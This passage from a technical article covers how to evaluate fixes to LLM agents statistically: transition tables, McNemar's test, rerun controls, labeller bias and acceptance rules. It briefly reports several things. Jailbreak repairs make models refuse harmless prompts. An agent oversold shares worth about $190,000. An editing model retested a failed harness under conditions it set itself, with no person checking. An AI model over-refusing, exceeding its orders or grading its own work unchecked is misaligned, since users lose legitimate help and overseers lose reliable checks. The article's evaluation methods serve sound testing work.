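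The MAST conversations exist only as recordings, so GPT-4o had to imagine how they would continue. The later error disappeared in 23% of these trials, and in about 70% the judge couldn't tell whether it had. Even so, 11 of the 23 candidate pairs passed. A pair could pass on a single repaired run, so some of the links are weak.

These results suggest that a repair can have good side effects as well as bad ones. But they can't show how often a repair causes a new error, because the method uses only runs in which B already occurred after A. The label "emerged", for an error that was absent before the repair and present after it, can therefore never apply. To find induced failures, a developer would have to give the second judge the failure modes that were absent from the original run.

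The method also compares the repaired run with the original rather than with an unrepaired rerun. Some of the later errors might have disappeared in a rerun without the repair, which would make the repairs look more effective than they were. Keeping the old tool results removes one source of random variation, but it also removes any new error that a different tool result would have caused.

GPT-4o wrote the repairs and served as both judges. The second judge's prompt also identifies which text came after the repair, which may bias the judge toward reporting an improvement. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments may be noisy. The accuracy scores they report are for a separate detector that labels errors in ordinary trajectories, so the scores don't show how reliable the two judges are.

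The detector uses the links between errors to guide its search. Once it has found one error, a second prompt asks it to check for others that tend to follow. Hou and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines precision (the share of its labels that are right) and recall (the share of the true labels that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With GPT-5 as the detector, the links raised F1 on TRAIL from 50.8% to 53.0% for general assistant tasks and from 43.1% to 63.3% for code repair. On MAST, F1 rose from 31.5% to 35.9%, still below what a detector would score by marking every mode in every conversation. That detector would have 30.5% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of at least 46.7%, higher than any model's in the paper's main MAST results. Hou and colleagues point out that a detector that never marked anything would also beat every model there on accuracy,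 with 69.5%. Reports of a labeller's accuracy should therefore include the scores of these two trivial labellers.

### When a fix changes what the labeller sees

A mitigation can change the labels without changing the failures. After the collaboration training, for example, the share of Qwen3-8B's messages on a mathematics task with language that identifies or corrects an error rose from 2.5% to 11.1%. This measure counts such language whether or not the corrections were right, and a judge could likewise mistake it for real checking. Some of the drop in failures labelled as missing verification might therefore come from wording, although the trained models also scored higher on the tasks.

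Longer trajectories can have a similar effect, because they give the agent more chances to make an error and the labeller more text in which to miss one. On TRAIL, GPT-5 without the links scored 27.8% for naming both the right error and its location in general assistant tasks, but 1.4% in code repair, where trajectories are longer on average. The tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not explain the whole gap.

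Missing records can also mislead a labeller. Shekkizhar and colleagues checked agents' claims against logs of activity on the agents' computers, and warn that gaps in these logs can make a true statement look invented. A fix that shortens or deletes tool results could therefore increase the number of apparent fabrications if the labeller sees only the shortened record.

A small calculation shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose a failure mode is truly present in a share *π* of runs. The labeller finds it in a share *s* of the runs that have it and wrongly reports it in a share *f* of those that don't. The rate it reports is

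*a* = *πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*.

Suppose the true rate is 40% both before and after a fix, and *f* is 5%. If the labeller finds 80% of the real cases before the fix, it reports a rate of 35%. If the new trajectories are harder to read and it finds only 60%, it reports 27%. The failure appears 8 points rarer, even though its true rate hasn't changed.

Blind labelling removes one source of this bias. The developer mixes trajectories from both versions, removes version names and dates, and hides whether each run passed. Hiding the result matters because a labeller who knows that a run failed may look harder for errors. Srinivasan and colleagues did not take this step. Converting tool calls to a common format also helps, but it cannot fully hide a fix that visibly changes how the agent works.

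The developer should also label trajectories from both versions with the same model, prompt and definitions. If the provider has updated the labelling model since the old trajectories were labelled, the developer needs to label them again. Chen and colleagues used one judge and one prompt for both sets of conversations. Labelling some trajectories twice also shows how often the labels differ between runs, which limits how small a change the count can detect.

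A fixed labeller can still read one version less accurately than the other, as in the calculation above, so people need to check a random sample from each. The samples must include runs in which the labeller found nothing, because those are where missed failures would be. The checks provide separate estimates of *s* and *f* for each version, and the developer can then correct the reported rate:

*π* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

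In the example, the corrected rate is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) before the fix and (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) after it, or 40% both times. If the developer had checked only the old version and used its figures for both, the corrected rate after the fix would have been 29%, and the false improvement would have grown from 8 points to 11.

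## Comparing the distribution before and after a fix

If runs of both versions are labeled with the same outcome categories, a developer can compare each task's outcome before and after a fix. In an invented example, a coding agent attempts 200 tasks once with its old editing tool and once with a new one. Each run ends in a success, a malformed edit that the agent never recovers from (the targeted failure), a wrong solution or a timeout. Each row of the transition table takes the tasks that had a given outcome before the fix and shows their outcomes after it.

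| Before the fix | Success after | Targeted failure after | Wrong solution after | Timeout after | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84 | 1 | 11 | 4 | 100 |
| Targeted failure | 16 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 40 |
| Wrong solution | 6 | 1 | 31 | 2 | 40 |
| Timeout | 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Total after | 108 | 8 | 56 | 28 | 200 |

The targeted failure fell from 40 tasks to 8, a drop of 80%, but the success rate rose only from 50% to 54%. Of the 34 tasks that no longer had the targeted failure, 16 succeeded and 18 failed in another way, 12 with a wrong solution and 6 with a timeout. Another 8 tasks that had failed in other ways also succeeded, bringing the total of newly successful tasks to 24, but 16 tasks that had passed now failed.

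You can't see most of this from the totals alone, which would be the same if all 100 earlier successes had remained successes and 8 of the targeted failures had become successes. A developer might install a fix with that result at once, but would want to look into the 16 disruptions before installing this one.

*Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in a real agent, whose harness was revised by a language model in several rounds. The agent ran Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that involve several apps. With the first harness, 384 tasks failed because the agent couldn't produce or execute working calls to the apps. With the final harness, 216 of these tasks succeeded, 150 failed because the agent changed the wrong things or gave a wrong answer, and 18 still had the original problem. So of the 366 tasks that no longer had the original problem,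 41% failed in another way. Each harness ran only once. Each failed task also got only the first label that matched in a fixed order, so some of the later errors may already have been present with the first harness.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares the number of recoveries with the number of disruptions. It ignores the 160 tasks in the invented example whose result, pass or fail, stayed the same, because they favour neither version. If the fix had no effect on success, each of the 40 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, like the toss of a coin. The exact form of the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 16, in either direction:

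*p* = 2 × [C(40, 24) + C(40, 25) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.27.

A fix with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. The fix may still help, since an approximate 95% interval for the change in the success rate runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10. The 40 changed tasks would have to split at least 27 to 13 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

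The same test works for a single failure mode, by comparing the number of tasks that gained it with the number that lost it. Wrong solutions appeared in 25 tasks and disappeared from 9, which gives *p* ≈ 0.009, or 0.027 after Holm's correction for four tests. Timeouts appeared in 12 tasks and disappeared from 4 (*p* ≈ 0.08 before correction). In this example, the evidence that wrong solutions increased is much stronger than the evidence that the agent improved. A developer who tested only the success rate would find no significant change and might miss the error shift.

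The test assumes that tasks are independent. If ten of the tasks come from one project and the new tool mishandles that project's file format, all ten may fail together, and the *p*-value will be too small.

### Rates per task and shares of failures

Developers often report each failure mode as a share of all failures. This can make errors seem to have shifted when they haven't, as with Mistral's wrong patches in the file-tool experiment. Suppose the new editing tool had turned 32 of the targeted failures into successes and changed nothing else. The table compares that imaginary result with the one above.

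| Wrong solutions | Before | After, as in the transition table | After, if nothing else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 | 56 | 40 |
| Share of failures | 40% | 61% | 59% |
| Rate per task | 20% | 28% | 20% |

The shares after the fix are almost the same in both versions, although one has 16 more wrong solutions than before and the other has no additional ones. A failure mode's share of all failures grows when other failures become rarer, but its rate per task changes only when its own count changes. *Trace-to-Architecture* reports the rate of each failure category as a percentage of all test tasks.

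### The rerun as a control

Some of the 40 changed tasks would have changed without the fix. To find out how many, the developer needs to rerun the old version. *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* (Liu and Han, 2026) calls this rerun the control that most comparisons leave out.

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On one task set, the 45 tasks in the two hardest difficulty bands of SWE-bench Verified, swapping the harness flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did an unchanged rerun. Swapping the model flipped 26%. A harness swap replaces every tool and prompt at once, so a developer who makes a smaller change and sees 13% of tasks flip has no reason yet to attribute the flips to the change.

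The harnesses also did not have their own sets of tasks that they reliably won. For two of the models, Liu and Han found 12 cases in which the same pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both of two runs. The same harness won both times in 5 of these cases, and the winner changed in the other 7. A developer should therefore run the task again with both versions before reading a disrupted trajectory for causes.

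Equal numbers of flips don't rule out an effect, because the flips may mostly go one way. With one model, Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 percentage points fewer tasks than the other two harnesses on a larger set. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. In 34 runs the response ended at the limit, and 33 of those runs failed. Liu and Han then reran the 73 affected tasks twice at the original limit and twice at a higher one. With the higher limit, successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 runs, so the change may have helped, but the increase was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076).

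The number of tasks limits what a comparison can detect. Two runs on the 45 hard tasks disagreed on about six. McNemar's test gives *p* = 0.03 if all six favour the same version, but 0.06 if there are only five and all favour the same version. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, and would not reach an 80% chance of detecting a difference of any size. With 445 tasks, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points.

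For sets of a few hundred tasks or more, a rough formula gives the difference *d* that a comparison detects four times in five:

*d* ≈ 2.8 × √(*f* / *n*),

where *f* is the share of tasks that flip and *n* is the number of tasks. In the invented example, *f* is 20% and *n* is 200, so *d* is about 9 percentage points. The observed gain of 4 points was well below that. Detecting a true gain of 4 points would take about 980 tasks at the same flip rate.

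A single rerun can mislead as well. In Liu and Han's first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. The gap over both runs together was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

Rerunning the old prompt may be too weak a control for a fix that changes the prompt. Chen, Qian and Wang (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, tested tool-calling tasks on three model services and reworded the prompts without changing their meaning. Results varied 11 to 58 times as much between wordings as between reruns. They kept the models' sampling settings fixed, so their reruns probably varied less than long agent runs do, which would inflate the ratio. Still, a developer who adds an instruction can also test a reworded version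 of the old prompt with the same meaning, to see how much of the effect comes from the instruction's content.

If a language model grades the results, the grading should be rerun too. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), regrading the same answers moved the total score by only about a point but changed 21.2% of individual outcomes.

### Subtracting the ordinary variation

A rerun also produces a transition table, which shows how tasks move between outcomes when nothing has changed. In the invented example, suppose the developer reruns the old version on the 200 tasks. Each cell below gives the number of tasks after the fix, with the rerun number in parentheses.

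| First run of the old version | Success | Targeted failure | Wrong solution | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84 (87) | 1 (5) | 11 (6) | 4 (2) |
| Targeted failure | 16 (5) | 6 (27) | 12 (6) | 6 (2) |
| Wrong solution | 6 (6) | 1 (6) | 31 (26) | 2 (2) |
| Timeout | 2 (2) | 0 (2) | 2 (2) | 16 (14) |

In the rerun without the fix, 13 tasks went from success to failure (disruptions) and 13 went from failure to success (recoveries). After the fix, there were 16 disruptions and 24 recoveries, so the fix added about 3 disruptions and 11 recoveries beyond ordinary variation.

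The top row also shows why a disruption can involve an exposed failure. After the fix, 11 tasks went from success to a wrong solution, compared with 6 in the rerun, but 1 went from success to the targeted failure, compared with 5 in the rerun. Some tasks succeed only part of the time. If such a task were run again with the old tool, it might end in a malformed edit. With the new tool, the agent gets further and writes a wrong solution, which then replaces the malformed edit rather than a success.

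One rerun gives only a rough estimate, because the counts in both tables are subject to chance. More runs help. Let *pᵢ*(*a*) be the probability that task *i* ends in outcome *a* with the old version, and *qᵢ*(*b*) the probability that it ends in outcome *b* with the new one. The expected number of tasks in a cell, beyond ordinary variation, is the sum over all tasks of

*pᵢ*(*a*) × [*qᵢ*(*b*) − *pᵢ*(*b*)].

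To estimate the fix's effect, the developer runs each version several times and builds a table for every pairing of an old run with a new one. The developer also builds a table for every pairing of two different old runs, counted in both orders. The estimate is the average of the old-new tables minus the average of the old-old tables. To get an interval for each cell, the developer resamples whole tasks, keeping all runs of a task together. Treating five runs of one task as five separate tasks would make the intervals too narrow.

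Repeated runs can also reveal a loss of reliability that doesn't show up in the average success rate. In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 four times with each of several harnesses. With the model GPT-6-sol, the original harness passed 78.7% of runs, and one edited automatically by a method called AHE passed 78.1%. But the number of tasks solved in all four runs fell from 61 to 54, and the number with mixed results rose from 16 to 26. Someone who relies on the agent to do the same job every day would notice that difference.

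### Restarting both versions from the same point

A transition table can show that a task that used to fail because of a malformed edit now ends in a wrong solution, but it can't show whether the new tool caused the change. To find out, the developer can save the state of a run and continue from it with both the old and new versions of the agent. The experiment on failed actions in an agent's context used the same approach, pausing household tasks partway through.

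To test for exposure, the developer takes runs in which the old editing tool failed, applies the edit the agent meant to make, correcting only the copying mistake, and lets the old version continue. In the invented example, 18 of the 34 freed tasks failed later with the new tool. If the old version also fails on about 18 of the 34, the new tool has only exposed those failures. If the old version fails on only 8, the new tool probably induced about 10 of the 18.

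To test for induced failures among tasks that used to pass, the developer takes successful runs of the old version, saves the state just before the first edit, and runs both versions from that state many times, so that they start with the same files and history. If the new version fails clearly more often, something in it causes failures from that point on. Repeating the test from a second state, saved just after the edit, helps show where the problem occurs. If the new version does worse only from the earlier state, the damage probably happens during the edit, for instance because the tool changes the wrong function. If it does worse from both, at least part of the cause comes after the edit.

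The saved state has to include everything the agent may use later, including files, databases, running programs and the conversation. The conversation causes the most trouble because it contains calls to the old tool, which the new version may not have, and this mismatch can itself confuse the model. Restarting from the earliest point that still serves the purpose leaves fewer of these calls in the conversation. Results also vary between restarts, so the developer needs many restarts across many tasks. Three failures in ten restarts with one version and four in ten with the other are weak evidence that the versions differ.

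*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that does part of this work. The tool saves the input and output at each boundary in a run, meaning each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so the run repeats exactly and makes no model calls. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, while the others return their recorded outputs.

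In one recorded incident, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares misread the amount as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. To test a repair, Chronicle reuses the model's recorded order but runs the trading tool live. The old tool places the same order again, while a tool that limits order size blocks it. Ordinary test software that replaces every call with its recorded result never runs the repaired tool, so it produces the same result for both.

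Chawla and Koul tested six such incidents. In every case, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on both the repaired code and harmless edits. They then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see whether the tests would detect them. Of the 82 changes that affected behaviour on the recorded input, the tests caught 51. The other 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label, and the tools still blocked the unsafe action. The remaining 110 changes did not affect behaviour on the recorded input, which shows how little a single incident covers.

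The six incidents were short and their model calls were simulated, so the results show that the replay mechanism works but are weak evidence about real agents. Chawla and Koul built Chronicle to check whether a repair stops a known incident, and did not use it to separate exposed from induced failures. To separate them, a developer could replay the record up to the saved point and run the rest live with each version. The record holds the outputs of earlier tool calls but doesn't recreate their effects, such as changed files, so the developer would also need a copy of the environment from that point.

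### Harmless cases close to the repaired one

A fix is most likely to do damage on cases similar to the failure it targets, and a general test set may contain few such cases. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., 2026) tested for this damage in repairs of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it should refuse. The repairs changed the model's internal activity while it ran, not its weights. The study used chat models rather than agents, but the test design also applies to agents.

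For each prompt that had produced a harmful answer, Canesse and colleagues generated 29 related prompts. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, which the repaired model should also refuse. The other ten were harmless, and the repaired model should answer them. Five of these had the same structure as the original prompt, and five reused its alarming words. The researchers also gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

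The table shows three repair methods on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from Llama and Mistral and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma. All changes are in percentage points compared with the unrepaired model.

| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST, Llama 8B | +50.3 | −26.3 | −0.07 |
| CAST, Gemma 4B | +40.3 | −22.0 | −0.52 |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | +41.0 | −3.4 | −10.29 |
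| AdaSteer, Mistral 7B | +45.0 | −3.2 | −11.85 |

With CAST, scores on MMLU, the general benchmark, barely moved, but the models began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbours. A developer who checked only MMLU and the harmful prompts would have called both repairs a success. With the other two methods on Mistral 7B, MMLU scores fell while results on the neighbours hardly worsened. A developer therefore needs to test both the harmless neighbours and general ability.

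To test a fix to an agent, the developer can build harmless neighbours of the targeted failure, which are similar tasks that the fix might break. If the fix is an instruction telling a spreadsheet agent to fill in a best estimate when it is unsure, the neighbours are tasks whose answer cell should stay empty. For a new editing tool that accepts near matches, they are edits to files with two almost identical functions. For a detector that stops repeated tool calls, they are tasks in which the agent has to wait and check the same reading again. The old version should already pass these tasks, so that any new failures stand out.

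In a larger test set, developers can compare results for groups of similar tasks before and after a fix. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks on which the agent behaves alike and looks for groups whose results fall. It argues that one newly failed task is too little evidence about a system that varies from run to run, while the total score doesn't show which behaviour got worse.

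### Severity and cost

The counts so far treat all failures as equal, but a timeout may waste a few minutes while a wrong solution that looks right can reach customers. A developer can give each failure mode a weight for the harm it does and compare the weighted totals:

*L* = Σ *wₘ* × *rₘ*,

where *rₘ* is the rate of failure mode *m* per task and *wₘ* is its weight. In the invented example, suppose a malformed edit and a timeout each have a weight of 1 and a wrong solution has a weight of 3. The loss per task rises from 0.90 before the fix to 1.02 after it, even though the agent solves more tasks. The two versions break even when a wrong solution is 1.5 times as bad as a visible failure. Publishing the break-even weight is often more useful than publishing a single weighted score, because readers can judge for themselves which side of it they are on.

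*Trace-to-Architecture* includes a clear case in which mild failures became less common and severe ones more common. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, some wrong actions end the task at once with a score of −100. Qwen3.5-9B tried 241 tasks with a minimal prompt and again with ReAct, a standard loop in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. The share of runs with frequent format errors fell from 13% to 3%, while the share with fatal failures rose from 29% to 62%. In 61.9% of the additional fatal failures, the agent made progress earlier than it had with the minimal prompt, then took a fatal action with steps still left. This suggests that getting further gave the agent more chances to take a fatal action, but 34.1% of the additional failures included behaviour that contradicted the prompt, so ReAct may also have made the agent worse.

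An average score can rise while the worst failures become more common. A method that gave Qwen3.5-27B a memory of earlier tasks raised its mean score in ScienceWorld from 23.1 to 29.5, but fatal failures also rose, from 27.9% to 30.3%. The increase in fatal failures is small enough to be chance, but a developer would notice it only by counting them separately.

For safety rules, some developers replace weights with a fixed requirement. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes requiring an agent to pass every safety case in all of three to five trials, and allowing a lower threshold, such as 95%, for ordinary cases. But five trials are a weak check on any one case. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of runs will pass all five trials 59% of the time. It takes 59 runs without a violation to rule out a violation rate of 5% with 95% confidence.

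Cost needs a similar comparison. The cost per success is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. Liu and Han ran the model GLM-5.3-Flash twice on all 45 hard tasks in each harness. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, at 4.28 yuan per success, and OpenCode succeeded in 36 of 90, at 1.36 yuan. The difference in successes was too small to distinguish from chance.

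When deciding whether to adopt a fix, the cost of each additional success matters more than the cost per solved task. Suppose that in the invented example the new editing tool raises the cost of a run from $1.00 to $1.20. The cost per solved task rises only from $2.00 to $2.22, but the 8 additional successes cost $40 in total, or $5 each. By the same calculation, each of Claude Code's 5 extra successes in Liu and Han's comparison cost about 25 yuan, if they were real. Costs, like successes, vary between identical runs, so a change in either should be compared with reruns of the unchanged agent. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran each unchanged agent three times to measure both kinds of variation.

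### Acceptance rules that protect solved tasks

An acceptance rule sets in advance which results will lead the developer to keep a fix. Under a rule based on the total score, the developer keeps a fix that causes any number of disruptions as long as recoveries outnumber them. Some newer methods also take the disruptions into account, such as *AgentDevel* (2026), which bases its decision on the tasks that go from pass to fail and from fail to pass.

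The rule in *Trace-to-Architecture* has three conditions, which the model that edits the harness writes down before each test. The target tasks must improve as specified, a chosen set of protected tasks must still succeed, and the records must show that the edit took effect during the runs. The last condition matters because results can improve by chance even when the fix never activates.

The method's results on ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, show how protecting solved tasks can improve a fix. The agent, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes picked up the wrong kind of object, such as a cup instead of a mug. The editing model added a check that rejected such actions. Together with other changes, this raised the number of completed training tasks from 85 to 98 out of 120. But 17 tasks that had succeeded now failed, so 30 that had failed must have now succeeded. McNemar's test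 on these 17 losses and 30 gains gives *p* ≈ 0.08.

Successes on tasks that required handling two objects had fallen from 17 to 7. The editing model read all 17 disrupted trajectories and found that in 16 of them the first error was an action the agent took too early, such as picking up a second object while still holding the first. It added checks for those errors. On a sample of 32 tasks, the checks raised completions from 21 to 31, and did so again in a repeat. Written tips, tested separately, added nothing, and the editing model withdrew them. The resulting harness completed 118 of the 120 training tasks, which were the tasks it had been developed on. On tasks in new rooms, it completed 99.0%, compared with 77.4% for the minimal prompt.

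*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, a system that diagnoses failed trajectories, writes repairs and uses a similar rule. HarnessFix tests each repair on tasks it didn't use for the diagnosis. It keeps the repair only if the targeted flaw becomes rarer and the number of newly failed tasks stays within a limit. Chen and colleagues also ran the system without this rule. The table shows average success on the final test tasks over three runs.

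| Benchmark | Test tasks | Original harness | Repairs without the rule | Repairs with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 60 | 43.3% | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 45.3% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 90 | 36.7% | 39.3% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 34 | 17.6% | 24.5% | 26.5% |

The rule improved results on all four benchmarks by 2.0 to 6.1 points. Each difference amounts to four tasks or fewer, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single result. Removing the rule also removed the check that the targeted flaw had become rarer, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from protecting solved tasks.

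A rule that forbids any disruption will reject many good fixes. Suppose a developer protects 20 tasks, each of which the old version passes 95% of the time. A harmless fix would pass all 20 in a single run only 36% of the time. The developer can choose protected tasks that the old version has passed in many runs, or retest a failed task several times and reject the fix only if the task's pass rate has clearly fallen.

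Retesting the whole fix until it passes has the opposite problem, since even a harmful fix will eventually pass by chance. In one round of *Trace-to-Architecture*, a candidate harness failed its conditions because two protected tasks failed and neither of its new blocking rules activated. The editing model then tested the same harness on 52 new tasks with new conditions, and the harness passed. Using new tasks was sensible, but the final decision should count the earlier failure too. The editing model also wrote and judged its own conditions, with no person checking them.

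A rule can also allow for inconclusive results. *AgentAssay* (2026) marks each test as pass, fail or inconclusive, and sends inconclusive results to a person. The invented example would probably be inconclusive, because its gain in successes is within ordinary variation but its rise in wrong solutions is not, and whether to keep the fix depends on how harmful a wrong solution is.

A fix that does best in a first comparison needs a second one, because when a developer tries many changes and keeps the best, part of its lead is luck. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three changes to a small coding agent did best in a first test with 96 runs each. On new tasks, their effects were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 percentage points, and none passed the test for a real improvement.

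### A protocol for testing a fix

1. Before running the new version, write down the targeted failure, the other failure modes, the severity weights and the acceptance rule.
2. Choose four sets of tasks: a general set, tasks that the old version reliably solves, harmless neighbours of the targeted failure, and a fresh set to hold back for the end. Use the flip rate to check that the general set is large enough.
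3. Run the old version at least twice and the new version as often, alternating between them so that changes at the model's provider affect both. For a prompt fix, add a harmless rewording of the old prompt.
4. Label all the runs together without revealing which version produced them, and check samples by hand.
5. Build the transition tables for the fix and for the reruns, using counts or rates per task, and subtract one from the other.
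6. Apply McNemar's test to success and to each failure mode, or compare averages per task if there are several runs, and correct for the number of tests.
7. Rerun the disrupted tasks, then read the trajectories of those that keep failing.
8. For any failure mode that grew, restart both versions from the same saved points to separate exposed failures from induced ones.
9. Calculate the weighted loss and the cost of each additional success.
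10. Apply the acceptance rule, and test a fix that passes once more on the fresh tasks before releasing it.
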